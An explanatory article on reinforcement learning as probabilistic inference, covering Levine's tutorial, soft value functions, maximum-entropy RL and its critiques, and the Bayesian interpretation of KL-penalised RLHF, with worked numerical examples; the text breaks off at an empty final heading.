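# Reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference: Levine's tutorial and the Bayesian reading of RLHF

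## What are the two problems that the tutorial joins?

Control as inference treats decision-making as a probability problem. One assumes that things have gone well and infers which actions probably led there. Each action gets a probability, and these probabilities become the rule for acting. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, worked this out for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. The match holds for a slightly altered kind of reinforcement learning that rewards randomness in behaviour as well as success. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, applied the idea to language models. They argued that the usual way of training these models on human judgements amounts to a Bayesian update of the original model.

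Acting and inferring have mostly belonged to different research traditions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as an "inference culture", whose task is to understand the world, and reinforcement learning as a "control culture", whose task is to act in it. Levine starts from a similar divide. The conventional framework adds rewards to a probability model from outside, which makes finding a good plan look fundamentally different from inference.

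### Acting for reward

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that acts in steps. At step t the agent finds itself in a state s_t and picks an action a_t, which earns a number, the reward r(s_t, a_t). The dynamics, a probability distribution p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), then produce the next state. A policy π(a | s) is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems a neural network computes it, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. A trajectory τ is one complete sequence of states and actions, from step 1 to the last step T, and its probability is a product:

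p(τ) = p(s_1) × ∏_t π(a_t | s_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The standard objective is to find the parameters that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

maximise over θ: E[ r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_T, a_T) ]

The average is over the trajectories the policy produces. Many treatments discount later rewards. Levine leaves the discount out and notes that giving every action a small chance of ending the episode can restore it.

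Suppose a courier chooses each morning between a river road and a hill road. The parcel arrives on time on 30% of days by the river road and 90% by the hill road, and an on-time delivery earns a reward of 1. A courier who takes the river road on 80% of days has an expected daily reward of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. Taking the hill road every day raises this to 0.9, the highest possible. The standard objective doesn't reward variety in the agent's choices, so when the agent sees the full state, at least one of the best policies involves no randomness.

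Writing text can be described in the same way. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) treTreats the tokens written so far as the state and the next token as the action. A token is a word, part of a word or, in that paper's melodies, a note. The next state is the old sequence with one token added, so the policy is the only source of randomness. Random dynamics cause a difficulty in Levine's derivation that therefore does not arise for language models.

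### Updating on evidence

Now put an observer at the other end who sees when the parcel arrives but not which road the courier took. The observer knows the courier's habits, 80% river and 20% hill. This is the prior, the distribution held before any evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each possibility: 0.3 for an on-time arrival by the river road and 0.9 by the hill road. When the parcel does arrive on time, Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and divides by the total:

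P(hill | on time) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

The result is the posterior, 57% river and 43% hill. Statisticians call the denominator, 0.42, the evidence or the normalising constant, because dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the courier now adopts the observer's posterior over actions as a policy. The share of on-time deliveries rises from 42% to about 56%, still well below the 90% that always choosing the better action would give. Conditioning on success shifts behaviour towards the better action, but the posterior still reflects the old habit through the prior. Levine closes this gap by introducing an "optimality" variable that ties the likelihood to the reward, and by altering the objective so that the softer policy is the best one.

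### Entropy and KL divergence

The alteration needs a measure of randomness. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

and with natural logarithms a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.325, and a coin that always lands heads has zero.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(x) log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

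It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, though, because the order matters. Let p be the fair coin and q the coin with 90% heads. Then

KL(p, q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.511

KL(q, p) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.368

If q is 100% heads, KL(p, q) is infinite, because p produces tails half the time and q gives tails zero probability. But KL(q, p) is only 0.693. KL averages over the first distribution in the brackets, so an outcome that distribution never produces adds nothing to the divergence, however common it is under the other.

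The figure 0.368 is also 0.693 − 0.325, the entropy of the fair coin minus that of the biased one. In general, the divergence of q from a uniform distribution equals the largest possible entropy minus the entropy of q, so rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from a uniform policy. If a language model takes the place of the uniform policy, the entropy bonus becomes the KL penalty of RLHF.

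### Variational inference

The courier has two roads, so the evidence is a sum of two terms. For text, the sum has a term for every possible continuation. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a model write continuations of 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which makes more than 10^112 candidates. Nobody can add up that many terms, and without the sum, Bayes' rule gives only relative probabilities.

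Variational inference gets round the sum by turning inference into optimisation. As Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, explain it, one picks a family of manageable distributions and searches it for the member q with the smallest KL(q, posterior). That quantity contains the unknown evidence too, but only as an added constant. Writing the posterior as prior × likelihood / evidence and expanding the logarithm gives

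log evidence = KL(q, posterior) + [ E_q(log likelihood) − KL(q, prior) ]

The left side does not depend on q, so making the bracket larger makes the divergence from the posterior smaller by the same amount. The bracket contains no evidence term. It is usually called the evidence lower bound because a divergence is never negative, so the bracket can never exceed the left side. For the courier, the log evidence is log 0.42 ≈ −0.868, and three candidates for q score as follows.

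| Candidate q (river, hill) | Expected log likelihood | KL(q, prior) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% (the prior) | −0.984 | 0 | −0.984 |
| 57%, 43% (the posterior) | −0.733 | 0.134 | −0.868 |
| 0%, 100% (always hill) | −0.105 | 1.609 | −1.715 |

The posterior reaches the bound exactly. "Always hill" best explains the parcel's on-time arrival, but it differs so much from the courier's known habits that it scores worse than making no update.

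Variational inference minimizes KL(q, posterior), the "reverse" direction, rather than KL(posterior, q), the "forward" one, mostly for convenience. The forward direction averages over the posterior, and *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (2021) points out that computing it would require already knowing the posterior. The reverse direction averages over q, which one can sample at will. Zhang, Bütepage and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Variational Inference*, note that the two directions lead to different approximation methods; the forward one is used in expectation propagation.

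The choice of direction matters whenever the family does not contain the posterior. Levine gives an example with a single action on a line, where −1 and +1 earn a high reward and 0 a low one, and where the policy can have only one peak. Supervised learning minimises the forward divergence, so the policy has to cover both good actions and is centred on 0, the worst choice available. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, so the policy can concentrate on one good action and leave out the other, which reduces variety. Blei and colleagues report that variational inference generally underestimates the spread of the posterior, and they attribute this to its objective.

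### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It can then continue text fluently, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that turn it into an assistant. Lambert (2025) describes the basic recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Lambert adds that RLHF is now only one part of what developers call post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The "pretrained" model that enters the reinforcement learning stage has therefore usually had some tuning already. The term "reference model", written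 π0, refers to the model that enters this stage, whether or not it has been tuned.

In a simple example, Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Human labellers saw the opening of a passage with four continuations and picked the best, for instance the most positive and happy one. A second network, the reward model, gave each continuation a score r. It was trained to predict the labellers' picks, on the assumption that people choose a continuation with probability proportional to exp(r). If one continuation scores 1 and the other three score 0, the predicted chance that people choose the first is about 48%. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce continuations with high scores. With 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for positive sentiment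 and 86% for vivid description.

Reward was not the whole objective. In the notation of Korbak and colleagues, who write x for a complete text, KL-regularised RLHF maximises

J(θ) = E[r(x)] − β KL(πθ, π0)

where πθ is the trained model, which also supplies the texts x over which the average runs, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Text by text, the penalty is β log[πθ(x)/π0(x)]. A text that the trained model has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference model costs 2.3β. For summaries of news articles Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a tenfold rise had to bring about 0.23 of extra reward to pay for itself, on a scale where rewards under the original model had a standard deviation of 1.

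They gave practical reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the model's output close to the kind of text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, while the labellers judged only style.

Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to tune networks that compose melodies and design molecules. The rewards in that work came from hand-written rules, such as those of music theory, which could not be relied on to capture everything that makes a tune good. Jaques and colleagues therefore penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the original network, which they called a "prior policy". "Prior" is a Bayesian term, and they measured the divergence in the reverse direction, as variational inference does. Yet the connection to Bayesian inference did not become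 common knowledge among people who trained language models. In 2022, when RLHF was already popular, Korbak and colleagues wrote that the motivation for the penalty was "not widely understood".

### Earlier work on control as inference

Jaques and colleagues derived their method from KL control, developed by Emanuel Todorov, Hilbert Kappen and others, in which an agent maximises reward minus a penalty for any departure from a prior policy. Levine includes this work in the history he reviews, so the tutorial and the RLHF penalty have a common source.

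Levine begins that history with Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the path of a system from noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In these problems, the average action of the maximum-entropy policy equals the best deterministic action. In other problems the two generally differ, so inference is not just another name for ordinary optimal control. Todorov (2006) described a class of problems in which the agent in effect chooses its next state directly, which makes the equations unusually easy to solve. Kappen (2011) reached the same solution in continuous time by treating behaviour as a diffusion process. Toussaint (2009) adapted expectation propagation to planning.

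Brian Ziebart worked on the opposite problem, inferring rewards from observed behaviour, and he and his colleagues published a maximum-entropy method for it in 2008. Levine takes the term "maximum entropy reinforcement learning" from their work. Levine writes that the derivations differ but the underlying framework and objective are the same. He calls the observation of this link "not a new one", and aims to give a unified and self-contained treatment that also connects the older results to the deep reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

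## How does Levine turn reinforcement learning into inference?

The observer in the courier example could apply Bayes' rule because an on-time delivery is an event with a probability. A reward is only a number, so Levine first invents an event whose probability depends on the reward.

### The optimality variable

Each step of the trajectory gets a yes-or-no variable O_t, the optimality variable, with

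p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t))

O_t doesn't correspond to anything in the environment. The probability of "yes" is 1 for a reward of 0, 0.37 for a reward of −1, and 0.007 for a reward of −5. A positive reward would produce a probability above 1, so rewards must be zero or negative.

Any rewards that have a maximum can meet this restriction without changing the posterior. Subtracting the maximum from every reward divides every exp(r) by the same number, which cancels when the posterior is normalised. The courier's average rewards, for example, are 0.3 by the river road and 0.9 by the hill road. If the courier has no prior habit, the posterior probability of the hill road is exp(0.9) / (exp(0.3) + exp(0.9)) ≈ 0.65. Lowering both rewards by 0.9 gives 1 / (exp(−0.6) + 1), which is also about 0.65.

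Levine grants that the exponential may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, and justifies it by the posterior it produces. Multiplying the probabilities of "yes" at all the steps adds up the rewards in the exponent. Conditioning on O = 1 at every step therefore gives

p(τ | O_1 = 1, …, O_T = 1) ∝ [ p(s_1) ∏_t p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ] × exp( Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) )

The bracket is the probability of the trajectory's states given its actions, and the last factor is larger for trajectories with a higher total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is known, the bracket is the same for every possible trajectory. One extra unit of total reward then makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. The formula has no term for the prior over actions because Levine assumes that prior is uniform. Any other prior can be included by adding its logarithm to the reward.

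Other definitions of the variable lead to other algorithms. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) give the example of the cross-entropy method, a planning technique that amounts to setting the probability of "yes" to one when the total reward passes a threshold, and to zero otherwise.

### Working backward from the last step

To act, the agent needs the probability of each action in its present state, given that every step from now on is optimal. Earlier steps drop out, because the state already contains everything that matters for the future. Levine computes these probabilities by starting at the last step and passing information backward. Two logarithms carry it:

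Q(s_t, a_t) = log p(O_t = 1, …, O_T = 1 | s_t, a_t)

V(s_t) = log p(O_t = 1, …, O_T = 1 | s_t)

At the last step Q is simply the reward. Averaging over the actions turns Q into V. If one drops a constant that comes from the uniform prior, the result is

V(s_t) = log ∫ exp(Q(s_t, a)) da

with a sum in place of the integral when the actions can be listed. One step earlier, with deterministic dynamics, Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}), and so on back to the first step. Bayes' rule then gives the policy:

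π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The Bellman equation in ordinary reinforcement learning is almost the same recursion, except that V is the largest Q. Levine calls his versions "soft" value functions because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a softened maximum. Two actions with Q values of 0 and −10 give a V of 0.00005, very close to the maximum of 0. Values of 0 and −1 give 0.31, and two values of 0 give 0.69. A state with several good actions is therefore worth more than a state with only one.

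For example, suppose the first move leads to one of two states, each with three actions. In the first state, all three actions give a reward of 0. In the second, one gives 0 and the other two give −10. The best total reward is 0 either way, so an agent that only maximises reward has no preference between the states. Their soft values are log 3 ≈ 1.10 and nearly 0, respectively, so the policy chooses the first state 75% of the time. This matches the trajectory posterior, in which three of the four trajectories with a total reward of 0 pass through the first state.

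### Reward plus entropy

This policy maximises a different objective from the standard one. With deterministic dynamics, a policy gives each possible trajectory the probability ∏ π(a_t | s_t), while the posterior is proportional to exp(Σ r). Putting both into the KL divergence gives

−KL(policy's trajectories, posterior) = E[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t | s_t) ] + constant

The policy's entropy is the average of −log π, so bringing the policy as close as possible to the posterior means maximising expected reward plus the policy's entropy at every step. This is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Exact inference makes the divergence between the policy and the posterior zero, so exp(Q − V) is the best policy for this objective.

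The courier's choice of road shows the trade-off between reward and entropy. Taking the hill road 65% of the time gives an average reward of 0.69 and an entropy of 0.65, for a total score of 1.34. Always taking the hill road scores 0.90, and choosing by a fair coin toss scores 1.29. The highest score any policy can reach is the soft value, V = log(exp(0.3) + exp(0.9)), which is also 1.34.

Many reinforcement learning programs add an entropy bonus as a rule of thumb, to stop the policy from settling too early. Levine points out that this usually raises entropy only in the states the agent visits. The full objective also draws the agent towards states where it will have more good options later, as in the 75% example.

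A temperature α sets the balance between reward and entropy. If the probability of "yes" is exp(r/α), the objective becomes reward plus α times entropy. The courier takes the hill road 65% of the time at α = 1 and 99.8% at α = 0.1. As α goes to zero, the entropy term vanishes, leaving ordinary reinforcement learning. The temperature adds no generality, since dividing every reward by α has the same effect.

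### What goes wrong when chance enters

For a language model, whose dynamics are deterministic, the derivation could stop here. In a random environment the backward step becomes

Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + log E[ exp(V(s_{t+1})) ]

where the average runs over the possible next states. The exponential sits inside the average, so the best outcome dominates it.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with no immediate reward and a uniform prior. The risky action is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or a state worth −10. The safe action always leads to a state worth −1. Exact inference gives the risky action a Q of log(0.5 + 0.5 exp(−10)) ≈ −0.69, higher than the safe action's −1, and a probability of 0.58.

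The figure 0.58 is correct as an inference, since 58% of the runs that turn out well begin with the risky action. It makes a poor policy because conditioning on success changes the dynamics as well as the actions. Given success, the risky action led to the good state with probability 0.99995, but the actual chance is one half, so the agent acts as if it could influence the coin. Rawat calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature".

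Levine's correction is to hold the dynamics fixed. The derivation switches to variational inference and restricts the approximating family to trajectory distributions with the true starting state and the true dynamics, so that only the policy can vary. The dynamics terms then cancel in the evidence lower bound, which again reduces to expected reward plus entropy. The backward step uses the plain average:

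Q(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + E[ V(s_{t+1}) ]

| Method | Q, risky | Q, safe | Probability of risky | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | −0.69 | −1 | 0.58 | −3.30 |
| Dynamics held fixed | −5 | −1 | 0.018 | −1.07 |

The corrected policy is no longer the exact posterior. In this example, the divergence between the two is still 0.84 at the optimum, because the family excludes every distribution in which the coin is biased in the agent's favour. So reinforcement learning matches inference exactly when the dynamics are deterministic, but when they are random, the match depends on a well-chosen restriction on the family.

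*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It shows that the common types of inference differ only in how they weight certain entropy terms, and that planning when outcomes are random requires a different weighting. On 5,000 small synthetic problems, an approximate version of this "planning inference" chose better actions than the other types when the dynamics were very random, but two of the established types did better when the dynamics were nearly deterministic.

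The same mistake appears in agents built without any optimality variable. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded trajectories to predict which action came before a given total reward. The user then specifies a high reward and takes the predicted action. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on a game with three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles sometimes gives a reward of 1 too, and it produced a third of the recorded games that ended with that reward. An agent that copies those games gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however much data it has. The trained Decision Transformer scored about −0.02. Their own method, which groups trajectories so that luck averages out within each group, scored 1.0.

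### What the framework produced

Two widely used algorithms, soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, follow from the soft value functions. Ordinary Q-learning moves its estimate of Q towards the reward plus the largest Q in the next state. Soft Q-learning replaces the largest Q with the soft maximum and computes the policy as exp(Q − V). Sampling from that policy is difficult when actions are continuous, such as the torques of a robot's joints, so soft actor-critic trains a second network, the actor, to approximate that policy.

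Levine cites a four-legged robot that earned reward for speed in any direction. Standard training would produce a policy that runs in one arbitrary direction. The best maximum-entropy policy runs in all directions equally often, which makes it a useful starting point for later training to run in a specific direction.

Soft actor-critic is still in use. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used a fast version to train simulated humanoids to walk over rough ground in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and then ran trained controllers on real robots. The fast version slightly outperformed a similar algorithm without the entropy term on several walking tasks. They suspect better exploration explains the difference, but did not test this separately. They started the temperature at just 0.001 and let the program adjust it.

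The entropy term can also do harm. In *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) built a problem in which the first action leads to a good or a bad state. In the good state, a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. An agent that can choose precisely should go to the good state. But at a temperature of 1, the soft values are about −0.61 for the good state and −0.31 for the bad one, because all actions in the bad state are equally acceptable. Soft actor-critic learned to go to the bad state, while PPO, a standard algorithm without this objective, learned the right choice. The same contrast appeared with a simulated quadrotor under realistic dynamics. More training would not help in the constructed problem, since the wrong choice is optimal for the objective. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 would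 help, because the soft values would then be about 0.84 for the good state and −0.93 for the bad one.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses the same model to infer a reward function from a person's demonstrations. It assumes that O = 1 at every step and looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Each change to the reward requires solving for the soft values again. Exact inference leads to the same optimism about chance here. Ziebart and colleagues avoided this in 2010 with a "causal" version of their method, which Levine shows is identical to variational inference with the dynamics held fixed.

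### The agent's own uncertainty

The correction deals with chance in the environment, but an agent may also be ignorant of the environment. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Repeated flips reduce uncertainty about the coin's bias, but the next flip remains as random as before. Uncertainty about the bias is called epistemic, and this kind of uncertainty gives an agent a reason to explore.

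In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that Levine's framework leaves out epistemic uncertainty. Its algorithms estimate rewards from experience and then treat the estimates as certain. The resulting "posterior" over actions generally has little relation to the probability that an action is best, given what the agent has seen.

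The first example from O'Donoghue and colleagues has N actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1. Action 2 always gives the same reward, either 2 or −2, and the agent considers the two equally likely until it tries the action once and learns which is correct. Each remaining action gives 0.999. They measured Bayesian regret, the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew the rewards from the start, averaged over the two possibilities.

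| Method | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|
| Optimal method | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | grows with N |

The optimal method tries action 2 at once, which gives a regret of 0 if the reward is 2 and 3 if it is −2. Thompson sampling samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the real one, so it tries action 2 with probability one half in each round. If action 2 is good, the delay adds an average regret of 1. If it is bad, the single try still gives a regret of 3. Soft Q-learning uses only the average reward of action 2, which is 0, while every other action gives about 1. With 100 actions and a temperature of 1, it tries action 2 about once in 270 rounds. Even at its best setting, its regret grows in proportion to N.

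The second example, DeepSea, requires a long plan. The agent starts at the top left of an N-by-N grid, drops one row per step and moves left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right every time to reach it. On a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that chooses at random would reach the reward about once in a million attempts. Thompson sampling and K-learning performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. This was true both with exact tables of values and with small neural networks.

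### K-learning and the 2023 follow-up

The 2020 paper proposes fixing this with K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in 2018. K-learning scores an action by log E[exp(Q)], averaging over the agent's beliefs about the action's true value. At a temperature of 1, the unknown action in the first example scores log(0.5 exp(2) + 0.5 exp(−2)) ≈ 1.33, which is more than the known payoff of 1. The same formula made exact inference too optimistic about random outcomes. Here the optimism is useful because trying the action removes the uncertainty about its value, whereas flipping a fair coin again doesn't change its odds.

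The exact average is hard to compute in larger problems, so K-learning uses an upper bound. In practice, it adds a temperature schedule to soft Q-learning, along with a bonus that shrinks as the agent visits a state and action more often. With these changes, regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps, a guarantee that soft Q-learning lacks.

The repair also replaces the reverse KL divergence with the forward one, because the reverse divergence lets a policy leave out an action that could turn out to be the best. O'Donoghue and colleagues use the forward divergence to measure how far K-learning is from the true probabilities that actions are optimal, and they prove a bound on this divergence.

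*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) replaces the exponential in Levine's definition of optimality with the probability, under the agent's beliefs, that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. Its example is a chain of L states with a final reward equally likely to be 1 or −1. Each move along the chain carries a tiny penalty, and leaving carries no penalty. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability one half at every state, so it needs on the order of 2^L attempts to reach the end.

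Asking at each state whether moving on is the best action gives the same even odds and fails in the same way. The new definition also takes into account how the agent reached that state. Under the best policy, the agent enters the chain only if the final reward is 1, so once it has taken the first step, it should continue to the end. With this policy, the agent reaches the end in two attempts on average.

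The new probability is usually too hard to compute, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with a method called VAPOR, which sets a separate temperature for every state and action. K-learning is nearly the special case where all temperatures are equal. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version of VAPOR with neural networks needed about a third fewer frames of play to match the peak score of a standard agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

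O'Donoghue and colleagues concede that algorithms from Levine's framework are easy to implement and to combine with neural networks, and that they can perform "extremely well in domains where efficient exploration is not a bottleneck". They object to reading exp(Q − V) as an agent's belief about which action is best, and to relying on that policy to discover rewards the agent has not yet seen. This objection does not affect the derivation itself.

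## In what sense is RLHF with a KL penalty Bayesian inference?

When a language model writes a text from start to finish, each next state is just the text so far plus the token it adds, so Levine's exact result applies. Korbak and colleagues used that result to explain the KL penalty, starting with what goes wrong without it.

### Reward without a penalty

If a complete text x is treated as a single action, the expected reward is an average of r(x) over texts. It is highest when all the probability sits on the text with the highest reward, or is split in any way among texts that tie for highest. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Better exploration would not prevent it, since it would only help training find the best text sooner. A better reward would not prevent it either, because even if r captured human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still write only the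 text or texts with the highest reward.

They concede that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best output. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) illustrate the collapse in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*. They trained GPT-2 with a reward of 1 for any text containing a chosen word, such as "Paris", and 0 for any other text. Repeating the word earned nothing extra, yet the model trained on reward alone ended up repeating "Paris" as often as it could. When the word was "Vampire", a single text, "The" followed by "Vampire" over and over, accounted for 1,576 of 10,000 samples. The objective does not require this repetition, because every text containing the word gets the same maximum reward. But it does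 not discourage it either, and a model that writes the word at every position is almost certain to get the reward.

### The target distribution

With the penalty, the objective is J(θ) = E[r(x)] − β KL(πθ, π0). Writing the divergence as an average and collecting the terms gives

J(θ) = E[ r(x) − β log( πθ(x) / π0(x) ) ] = −β E[ log( πθ(x) / ( π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) ) ]

The product π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) is the reference model's probability times a weight that grows with the reward. These products do not add up to one, so divide them by their sum, Z:

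π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

This is the target distribution. Putting Z π*(x) in place of the product gives

J(θ) = β log Z − β KL(πθ, π*)

The first term does not depend on θ, so maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. J reaches its maximum, β log Z, when the trained model equals π*. The divergence in the last line is measured from π*, unlike the KL penalty, which measures how far the model has moved from π0.

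Ziegler and colleagues mentioned this optimum in 2019 without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved it using the reverse KL divergence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The proof has the same form as variational inference, with π0 as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, Z as the evidence and J/β as the evidence lower bound.

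Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, π0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Target at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Target at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 |

At β = 1 the weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to Z ≈ 1.75. Three candidate models score as follows.

| Model | Expected reward | KL from π0 | J | KL from π* |
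|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.209 |
| Target | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 | 0 |
| Always answer C | 2 | 2.996 | −0.996 | 1.555 |

In each row the last two columns add up to 0.559, which is log Z.

Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises each weight to the fourth power. This is equivalent to four successive updates at β = 1, each using the previous posterior as its prior. The probability of answer C rises from 0.05 to 0.21, 0.52, 0.78 and then 0.91. Scores from four independent judges might justify that much confidence, but here the same score is counted four times. The target itself collapses as β approaches zero, so the penalty preserves less variety when β is smaller. At β = 0.25, a model that always gives answer C has a J of 1.25, just below the maximum of 1.27.

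In the target distribution, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, and an answer that the reference model never gives still has zero probability. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes RLHF as conditioning "in the limit", and distinguishes this from the stronger claim that models trained in practice are best seen as conditioned versions of the original.

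Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x) = β log[π*(x)/π0(x)] + β log Z. The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. In the example, C earns log(0.211/0.05) − log(0.389/0.25) ≈ 1 more reward than B. Direct Preference Optimization, a training method from 2023, uses this formula to fit the language model to people's choices between answers without a separate reward model.

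### What counts as evidence

Korbak and colleagues turn the reward into a likelihood by giving each whole text x an optimality variable O, with p(O = 1 | x) = exp(r(x)) and rewards of zero or below. In their example, r(x) is the log probability that x is inoffensive, so O = 1 means that the text is inoffensive. Z is then the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive, and π* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive.

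A learned reward usually doesn't correspond to any such event. If a reward model scores one answer 2 and another 1, O = 1 has no meaning beyond the formula that defines it. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, accordingly calls π* a Gibbs posterior, which is the result of a generalised Bayesian update that replaces the likelihood with a "pseudo-likelihood", here exp(r/β).

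In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. The RLHF derivation assumes that O equals 1 without anyone observing it, and the candidate texts are not hypotheses of which one is true. An ordinary posterior tends to concentrate on the truth as data accumulate, at least when the truth is among the hypotheses, whereas π* concentrates on the highest-scoring text as β falls, whether or not the score is accurate. RLHF does involve learning from data, but at an earlier stage, when developers fit the reward model to human comparisons.

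The reward model gives β = 1 a concrete meaning. Its training assumes that people choose a text with probability proportional to exp(r). If such a person chose from a very large number of texts drawn from the reference model, the distribution of the chosen text would approach π* at β = 1. A smaller β corresponds to a judge more decisive than the labellers whose choices the reward model predicts.

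### From text to agents

RLHF replaces Levine's uniform prior over actions with the reference model's next-token probabilities. J is then the maximum-entropy reinforcement learning objective at temperature β, with reward r(x) + β log π0(x).

Soft value functions also apply here. The soft value V of an unfinished text is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's possible completions, weighted by their probability. The target's probability for each next token is the reference model's probability times exp(V after the token − V before it).

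As Korbak points out, the target in RLHF is a distribution over whole texts and stays fixed throughout training. In soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, which came out of Levine's framework, the target is exp(Q − V) computed from the current estimates of Q, so it changes during training.

Agents that use tools or talk to people are a harder case, because some of the text, such as search results or a customer's replies, comes from outside the model and is not fully predictable. Multiplying the probability of the whole exchange by exp(r/β) would treat favorable responses as more likely than they are, which is the optimism Levine had to correct. The relevant target therefore holds the dynamics fixed.

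*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a current example of the Bayesian approach to agents, leaves this correction out. Its method is meant to bring the benefits of reinforcement learning to models that outsiders can query but not retrain. It runs 15 copies of an agent side by side. At chosen steps, a smaller, trained model estimates how much reward each run will still collect, and the method then tends to drop weak runs and duplicate strong ones. If the estimates were exact, the runs would get closer to samples from π* as the number of runs grew.

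Hwang and colleagues include the environment's responses in the prior, so their target favours lucky responses as well as good actions. This does little harm in a simulator, where one can discard an unlucky run and keep another, but one can't undo a bad reply that a real customer has already received.

The results were mixed. On a simulated shopping task with Llama-3.2-11B as the agent, Agentic Monte Carlo scored 0.625, compared with 0.562 for the best of 15 independent runs and 0.159 for a single run. On a crafting game with GPT-5.1, it scored only 0.790, compared with 0.889 for the best of 15 independent runs. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's runs were already so good and so similar that the value model learned little from them and pruned some promising ones. Each score is that of the most successful run, so the figures measure how well the search works, not whether the runs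 as a group follow π*.

### Choosing a target and approximating it

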